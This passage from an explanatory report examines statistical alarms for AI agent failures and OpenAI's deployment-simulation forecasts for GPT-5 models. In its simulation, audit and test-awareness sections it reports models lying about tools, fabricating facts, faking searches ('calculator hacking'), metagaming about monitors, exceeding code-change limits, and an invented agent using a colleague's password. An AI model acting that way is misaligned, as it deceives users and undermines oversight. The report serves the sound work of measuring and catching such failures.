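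*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists two standard measures for such alarms: the average run length, which is the average time before a false alarm, and the average detection delay. For the coding agent, a limit of 5 gives a false alarm about every 680 days and detects a doubling in about 16 days on average. Lowering the limit to 4 cuts the delay to 13 days, but false alarms then come about every 307 days.

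The total can also change after every task. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a surgical chart in which each bad outcome raises the total and each good one lowers it a little. With the same formula, a failed task would add 0.69 and a clean task would subtract 0.0002, so about 3,500 clean tasks would cancel out one failure.

These averages assume that the operator knows the normal rate exactly. Heidema and colleagues monitored chikungunya, a viral disease, among travellers returning from 86 countries, and estimated the normal rates from only three years of data. Widening the charts' limits to account for the uncertainty in these estimates cut false alarms from 12 to 1, but also cut detected outbreaks from 14 to 9. The researchers counted an alarm as false if they found no report of an outbreak, so some of these alarms may have detected real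 outbreaks. A new version of an agent has even less history, so its operator faces a harder trade-off between false alarms and missed problems.

Sequential tests suit staged releases, where engineers want to check the results constantly. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix, hoping to find faults early, repeatedly ran statistical tests designed to be used once. Each extra test raises the probability of a false alarm. A sequential test keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often engineers check the results.

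Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, provide a version that needs only the failures. If traffic is split evenly and the two versions are equally safe, the next failure is equally likely to come from either, even if the total traffic varies. The test starts with odds of 1 that the versions differ. After each failure, the simplest form of the update is

new odds = old odds × 2 × (a + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

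where n is the number of earlier failures and a is how many of them came from the version that has just failed. Stopping when the odds reach 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 20. Eight failures in a row from the new version raise the odds to 28 and stop the release. If the new version fails twice as often, the odds typically reach 20 after about 90 failures, 60 from the new version and 30 from the old. That takes about 150,000 tasks per arm, compared with 93,000 for a single planned test. Continuous checking therefore saves time when the new version is dramatically worse, but can cost time when the rise is moderate.

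Another option is to chart the number of tasks between consecutive failures. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, which concerns anaesthesia, notes that such a chart doesn't restart every month and may therefore reveal a change sooner. But a single short gap is weak evidence that the failure rate has risen. If the coding agent fails once in 5,000 tasks, the next failure has about a 5% chance of coming within 250 tasks, and doubling the failure rate raises that chance only to about 10%.

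For the most severe failures, the operator can send an alert for every confirmed event. Most of the charts in the inpatient study needed at least two failures before they could signal, which is too long to wait when a failure means a destroyed database. If the agent has been destroying production data once in 5,000,000 tasks, two alerts in the same month would be fairly strong evidence that the rate has risen, because an unchanged agent would produce two or more in only about 2% of months.

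### The rules on one invented series

In the series below, the coding agent has 20 serious failures in the first 30 days. Its failure rate doubles at the start of day 31, and it has 40 failures in the next 30 days.

| Days | Failures on each day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 11–20 | 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 8 |
| 21–30 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
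| 31–40 | 1, 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 | 13 |
| 41–50 | 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1, 2, 0, 2, 1 | 13 |
| 51–60 | 1, 3, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 3, 1 | 14 |

Since this series has no comparison group, the sequential test compares the known normal rate with twice that rate. It multiplies the odds by 2 for each failure and by 0.51 for each day, and raises an alarm when the odds reach 20. The monthly count raises an alarm as soon as a 30-day month reaches 29 failures. The burn-rate rule uses an objective that allows 20 failures in 30 days. No two failures in the series fall within the same hour.

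| Rule | False alarms, days 1–30 | First alarm after the change | False alarms in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly count of 29 | 0 | Day 52 | One in 29 months |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 0 | Day 47 | One in 23 months |
| Sequential test from day 1 | 0 | None by day 60 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
| Sequential test from day 31 | Not running | Day 41 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one |
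| One-hour burn-rate page | 20 | Day 31 | About 20 a month |
| Alert on every failure | 20 | Day 31 | About 20 a month |

The burn-rate page, which seems fastest, would have gone off on day 31 even if nothing had changed. The new version handles only about 139 tasks an hour, so one failure in an hour is a burn rate of 36, and the rule alerts on every failure. The three-day rule does little better, since it would open tickets on seven of the first 30 days when counted in whole days.

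The sequential test is quick when it starts at the moment of the change. If it starts on day 1, the 30 good days count as evidence against the later decline, so the odds fall to 0.002 by day 30 and recover only to 4.9 by day 60. A sequential test therefore suits a release, where the operator knows when the new version started. For a version already in production, the CUSUM is better because it can detect a change that begins on an unknown date, such as an unannounced update to the underlying model.

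### Repeated runs are not independent evidence

All these calculations treat failures as independent, but one developer may give the agent the same awkward task 20 times and get the same failure repeatedly. Statisticians adjust for such clusters with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per user, and ρ is the correlation between tasks by the same user. It is 0 if a user's tasks are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Suppose the 100,000 tasks come from 5,000 users with 20 tasks each, and ρ is 0.1. With failures this rare, that means that if one of a user's tasks fails, any other task by that user has about a 10% chance of failing too. The design effect is

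1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

The 100,000 tasks then contain only as much information as about 34,500 independent ones. The standard deviation of the monthly count rises from 4.5 to 7.6, so 27 failures would be less than one standard deviation above the average. A staged release that keeps each user on one version would need about 270,000 tasks per arm to detect a doubling.

The same adjustment applies to repeated runs of one prompt in a test. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied monitors that read a language model's internal activations. An operator needs at least 59 independent safe cases to certify with 95% confidence that a monitor will raise false alarms on at most 5% of safe cases, and rerunning a case doesn't add to that number. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent safe cases for this purpose, too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the monitor had no valid threshold.

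Clustering tends to increase false alarms from a CUSUM. Heidema and colleagues reduced the effect by grouping cases into four-week periods. An operator could instead count each user at most once a week. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops CUSUM-style alarms with proven limits on false alarms that hold even when the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution.

### Watching many indicators at once

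An operator that tracks several types of failure across three severity tiers and several groups of customers soon has dozens of indicators. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% with 5 indicators, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20. Related indicators often move together, so the actual chance may be lower.

A simple remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of indicators. With 20 indicators, each would get 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% even if the indicators are related. But to detect a doubling in any one indicator, the operator would need about 200,000 tasks per arm instead of 93,000. It may be better to let only a few severe indicators stop a release and to use the others to decide what to investigate.

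Gao calculated those percentages for repeated checks within a single task, where false alarms add up in the same way. The operator should therefore set a monitor's threshold by counting how many complete, harmless tasks trigger at least one alarm.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds this way for monitors that read a language model's output as it appears. On mathematical problems, a single fixed threshold flagged wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than more complicated sequential tests, but the sequential tests detected more of them. But a threshold may not keep its intended false-alarm rate on new tasks. In one of Gao's experiments, thresholds meant to raise false alarms on 10% of cases raised them on 18.7% to 20%.

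### Alerts that people learn to ignore

False alarms waste reviewers' time and make them less likely to respond to the next alert, an effect known as alert fatigue. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, depending on the combination, and the share would probably be much higher in production, where failures are rarer. Real and false alarms often had similar scores, so a stricter cut-off would have discarded many real ones too.

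Yan and colleagues developed a method that learns from trajectories already known to be safe and ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. When reviewers could read only 5% of the alarms, it found a third more false ones than the best existing method tested. A team that wants to find harm quickly could start with the alarms ranked least likely to be false, but it would then be slowest to reach any real failure that the method mistook for a false alarm.

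The choice of alarm rule also strongly affects the workload. Suppose the operator tracks 20 indicators that each behave like the invented series before the change. One-hour burn-rate pages would produce about 400 alerts a month, which would take 200 hours to handle at half an hour each. CUSUM charts with a limit of 5 would produce roughly one false alarm a month across all 20 indicators. The operator could then page someone for every CUSUM alarm and every confirmed event in the most severe tier, and leave the remaining failures for a weekly review.

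## Can the failure rate be predicted before release?

All these alarms depend on failures that have already happened to real users. Even a well-run staged release of the invented coding agent would cause about 19 extra serious failures before the operator could tell that the rate had doubled. An operator would rather know a new version's failure rate before anyone uses it. Developers already run large suites of safety tests before release, but the scores are a poor guide to what happens in production.

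### Why a test score is not a production rate

Test designers choose hard cases on purpose, so a test score alone doesn't give the failure rate in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents have to finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that model family, scored 83% for avoiding overwrites. The testers planted the changes, and the score doesn't show how often real tasks contain the same conflict, so the other 17% is not an estimate of how often the model destroys users' work.

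Real conversations don't help predict failure rates if they are selected for difficulty. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, come from production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts and in production. On the test, the model produced disallowed violent content more than twice as often as disallowed sexual content (16.9% against 6.7%). In production, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content (110.2 against 13.7 per 100,000 replies), so no single conversion factor could turn the test scores into the production rates.

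A test suite also covers only the failures that its designers thought of, and models can often tell that it is a test.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a method called deployment simulation to get around these problems. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
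2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs, and record that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user discusses a household budget with a chatbot and then asks it to look up the current interest rate. The simulation deletes the old model's answer, and the new model writes its own. A grader then checks whether the new model falsely claims to have looked something up. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain such a claim, the forecast failure rate is 20 per 100,000.

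This forecast predicts the failure rate the grader will measure in production, so it can match that measurement exactly even if the grader misses half of all failures both before and after release.

The method also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or where the conversation would go next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

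### The test on four GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, coding agents, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

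Graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used scores on the Challenging Prompts, which exist for nine of the content categories. To convert scores into rates, the researchers fitted lines to the scores and production rates of three earlier models, so each line had only three data points. For the other method, they assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

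They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the production results.

### Did it predict the direction of change?

In 13 comparisons between successive models, the rate of a type of disallowed content in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

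The gap between 12 and 7 is partly due to the extremism category. Every model had a perfect score on the Challenging Prompts for extremism, so the test could not predict a direction, and the researchers counted all three ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the test in 7. A test that can no longer distinguish between models has a real weakness, but ten comparisons are too few to measure the simulation's advantage precisely.

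Among the large changes, the simulation was wrong only about sexual content. It predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

### Did it predict the rate?

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This sounds impressive, but a high correlation mainly shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

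| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which the previous model's rate could not have shown. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have given an error of only about a factor of three.

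Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall than the previous model's rates, but the results did not support this. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the observed count. The published rates imply a median error for GPT-5.4 of a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

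The simulation predicted the new model's rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasises the large changes because they matter most for a release decision. That is reasonable, but nobody knows before release which categories will change a lot. The comparison also favours the simulation, because using the previous model's rate means forecasting no change, which is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category selected this way.

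The direction of the errors is a bigger concern for a release gate. All seven GPT-5.4 forecasts that missed by a factor of more than 1.6 were too low. If an operator had released the model because its forecasts were just under the limit, the actual failure rate would have exceeded the limit in each of those categories.

The simulation also has to find misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had used the method then. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight. The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found nothing new, although it could reliably detect only behaviours that occur in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies.

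### What changed after the forecasts were registered

Researchers preregister a study by filing their predictions and methods before they see the results, so they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. No one on the team looked at the production results until the next day. The update changed the forecasts but not the categories, the scoring or the statistical tests.

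After seeing the results, they found two errors, both of which had favoured the simulation. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts baseline estimates, and they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how many categories the simulation won at each stage. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were better.

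| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rate | Against the Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with errors corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either baseline. The final result against the Challenging Prompts falls just below the usual 0.05 cut-off, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning any of this. The changes don't suggest manipulation, since the researchers disclosed them and the corrections made their own method look worse. But the evidence that the simulation estimates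 rates more accurately than the existing tests is weaker than the summary implies.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 twice, once on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and once on conversations from its own.

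Suppose, for example, that a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 replies in production. The simulation gives 10 when it uses the new model's own conversations and 12 when it uses the old model's. The first simulation has the right model and the right requests, so the environment must be why its result is too low by a factor of 3. Using old requests raises the result from 10 to 12, a factor of 1.2. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of 2.5.

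In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, which they say they have since fixed.

Later results partly support this. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still warned of "significant biases" in its estimates. By July, when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2. But this test measures only the error from the simulated environment, not how accurate a forecast for a new model would be. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against production because it had changed the simulation so much in the meantime.

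Changes in measurement can make it misleading to compare published forecasts. OpenAI's April forecast for harassment by GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000 turns, and its July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, which is 85% lower. But the July simulation found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the measurement.

Before release, any operator can check the simulation environment by running the current version in it on last month's traffic and comparing the simulated failure rate with the measured one. If the simulated rate is wrong by a factor of three, the operator has little reason to trust the simulation's forecast for a new version.

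Rates can also change without a new model. In the study, the median variation within a single deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI had adjusted its models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasts should probably use the most recent conversations. A rule such as "no worse than the previous release" is also harder to apply, because the result may depend on which weeks the operator compares. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were checked against only two weeks of production data, so their accuracy over a longer period is unknown.

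### Can the method predict how often agents fail?

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files, servers and the results of earlier commands. A single trajectory can contain hundreds of tool calls, and an operator usually can't rebuild the conditions for each one exactly. Running an untested agent on live systems instead could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict.

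Williams and colleagues used a second language model to stand in for the tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- the original trajectory, so that it could repeat the real response when the agent issued the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run some commands for real
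- a database of past commands and responses from other trajectories
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued trajectories that GPT-5.4 had begun, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To measure realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same trajectory and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

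This is good evidence that the simulated endings look real to GPT-5.4, but they could look real and still produce the wrong failure rate. The same model simulated the tools and judged the result, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Also, if the simulation were wrong only in the one trajectory in 10,000 where the agent does something dangerous, the realism score would barely change, but the forecast for that failure could be useless.

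The invented coding agent finds a colleague's password and logs in to a database. If the old version never tried this, the original trajectory contains no response from the database, so the simulator has to predict whether the login would work and what the agent would find. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original trajectory is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, and a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to involve one.

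The study also simulated GPT-5.4 on trajectories from its own deployment, and OpenAI says the simulated rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This suggests that the simulation is accurate for a model whose behaviour is already known. For GPT-5.5, the study gives forecasts but no production rates to compare them with, so it doesn't show that the method can predict how often a new agent will fail.

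The simulation is more convincing as a comparison between two versions that start from the same point. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 and the comparison model continued the same internal trajectories, and GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories. Almost all of the additional misbehavior was low severity. Both models had a rate of 0.01% at the monitor's second-highest severity level, and nothing reached the highest. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on what code it could change, and to act when the user had only asked a question. Engineers can work on these problems without knowing exactly how often they will occur.

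OpenAI advises against treating these results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the agent differently from its own staff. The monitor may also have missed some failures. It flagged serious misbehaviour 97.6% of the time on 21 known transcripts, but only 69% on 63 borderline ones. To test how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure, the researchers removed each category's description from its instructions. It then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it rated 95% of them at least moderate. At the time, OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated serious or higher.

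### Can models tell a simulation from a test?

A forecast would be misleading if the model behaved well only because it recognised the simulation. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming (reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor its behaviour).

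Joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research includes an example of metagaming. In one test, an older model was told not to write code for its calculations. It considered writing code anyway because it might go unnoticed, then decided to obey because someone could see the code it ran.

Williams and colleagues report these rates for chat, simulated chat and several kinds of test:

| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
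|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulation is close to real use on all three measures and far from the alignment tests. The first column shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, not that it would notice one while working. The judge relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

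The 26.80% figure also calls for caution because it pools 15 different tests for scheming. One test, about sabotaging safety research, supplied more than half the transcripts and nearly all the mentions of an alignment test. Several other tests had no such mentions. A developer could raise or lower the pooled figure just by changing how often it ran each test.

The production figures come from automated monitors, which can raise false alarms. OpenAI manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a separate sample of ChatGPT traffic, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in internal coding work.

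Low awareness removes one reason for a model to behave differently in the simulation, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The simulation that matched real chat on all these measures still mispredicted the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has access to ChatGPT's private conversations. To see whether outsiders could use the method, the researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people who had these conversations received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to let their chats be published.

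Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for a rough estimate, but not for deciding whether a model meets a limit close to its forecast rate.

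The results were much worse for behaviour related to agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and identified six categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outside auditor of the coding agent would need a public collection of long tasks that involve tools, and would first have to check it against production data.

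Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was larger for some categories, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. The ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic that generates its own test conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. This agreement supports only the ranking, because the researchers had no production data from other companies to check the estimated failure rates against. The grader was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second grader gave almost the same ranking, but it too came from OpenAI.

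### Independent checks

As of December 2026, no outside team appears to have replicated the production forecasts. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch*, repeats OpenAI's results without testing them. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi complained that the system card's graph of the coding-agent results was hard to read. The complaint is fair because the main advantage of these forecasts is that people can check them later.

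Outside researchers are also working on tests that models can't recognise as tests. Ivanov says he has built tests for scheming that are indistinguishable from production data. If others confirm this, developers could make purpose-built tests less recognisable without replaying private conversations. Someone would still choose the situations, so the scores would not be failure rates in production.

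To replicate the result properly, another developer would have to publish its forecasts before a release, leave the graders unchanged, and then compare the forecasts with its own traffic. OpenAI's published study does not include that comparison for agents.

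## What does a record without failures show?

Tests and simulations often end without the failure that the operator fears most. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent completes 2,000 test runs before release and never destroys production data. Its observed failure rate is 0%, but an agent that destroys data in one of every 2,000 runs on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without doing so.

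### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a run fails, and assume that it is the same for every run and that runs don't affect one another. The chance that one run passes is 1 − p, so the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

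Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, after 2,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, 1,000,000 tasks a month would result in 1,500 destroyed databases a month, so the test rules out only agents that fail far too often to release. The true rate in the running example is one in 5,000,000, which is 7,500 times lower than the bound.

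The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.15%, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%. That probability would also depend on what the operator had reason to believe before the test.

Seeing one failure instead of none raises the bound only from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, or from 0.15% to 0.24% after 2,000 runs. The operator will usually learn more from investigating that failure than from the new bound.

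### When the grader misses failures

A clean record means that the grader found no failures. If its recall is r, each run produces a detected failure with probability p × r. The rule of three limits that product, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

p ≈ 3 ÷ (r × n)

With a recall of 50%, the bound after 2,000 runs doubles to 0.3%. The next table applies the formula to the invented coding agent and some of the limits its operator considered.

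| Rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed with perfect recall | Clean tasks needed with 50% recall | Time with 50% recall, at 1,000,000 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per 100,000 (previous release) | 30,000 | 60,000 | 2 days |
| 0.5 per 100,000 (harm ceiling) | 600,000 | 1,200,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 5,000,000 (destroyed data) | 15 million | 30 million | 30 months |
| 1 in 4 billion (aviation's target) | 12 billion | 24 billion | 2,000 years |

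The grader's recall is also uncertain. If the operator plants ten failures and the grader catches all ten, the same reasoning shows only that recall is probably above 74%. Without a reliable recall figure, the absence of top-severity alerts from OpenAI's internal monitor doesn't give a firm bound on the failure rate.

### One failure in 10 million conversations

Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, has the same limit. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

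1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

About nine out of ten such simulations would therefore not include the failure, so even a perfect grader could not detect it. A simulation of 10 million conversations would have a 63% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. If the service then handled 100 million conversations a month (an invented figure), users would encounter the failure about ten times in the first month.

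The calculation also assumes that the old conversations can trigger the failure. If the failure depends on a tool that the previous model didn't have, replaying more of that model's conversations may never reveal it.

### The detection limit in OpenAI's study

In their preregistered study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also made a prediction about absence. They predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate, and their audit found none. They derived the rate from four numbers:

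- a sample of about 700,000 replies
- a minimum of 10 occurrences before they relied on the audit to find a new type
- a maximum of 10 unknown types
- a 5% chance, at most, of missing any type that occurs above the rate

Dividing the 5% among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each. The detection limit is therefore the rate at which a type has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. A type that appears 10 times on average would fall short of 10 in nearly half of all samples. At an average of 20, the chance drops to 0.5%, which gives

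20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000 replies

This is much higher than the rule of three would suggest for a sample that large. Repeating the calculation with other requirements shows why.

| Requirement | Average occurrences needed | Limit per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 occurrence of a single type, 5% chance of missing it | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 10 occurrences of a single type, 5% chance of missing it | 15.7 | 2.2 |
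| 10 occurrences, up to 10 types, 5% chance of missing any | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 occurrences, up to 100 types, 5% chance of missing any | 23.7 | 3.4 |

The assumed number of unknown types has little effect on the limit, which rises by less than a fifth when 100 types are allowed instead of 10. Requiring 10 occurrences has a much larger effect.

The most important assumption is that the audit finds every type that occurs at least 10 times. If it needed 50 occurrences to recognise a new type, the limit would rise to 10 per 100,000. If it couldn't recognise a type at all, a larger sample would not help. The evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A rarer or better concealed behaviour could be harder to recognise even after 10 occurrences.

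Even if every assumption holds, a new type of failure just below the limit could occur almost 29 times per million replies. That rate may be acceptable if the failure is a chatbot using its browser as a calculator, but not if it is an agent destroying a database.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aviation's target for an aircraft system is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342 years of continuous flight for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

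Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. They also considered redundancy, in which several programs written by separate teams do the same job. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But programmers can make similar mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that joint failures are that rare would take as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

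The argument applies to an operator who adds a second monitor. Two monitors that each miss 10% of critical failures would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. If both are language models with the same blind spots, they might together miss nearly 10%. To show that the pair misses less than 1%, the operator would have to plant about 300 failures and find that the monitors together missed none of them.

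Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through prediction. Suppose someone starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has survived 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Likewise, after 1,000,000 tasks without a failure, the coding agent would have a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of completing the next 10 million.

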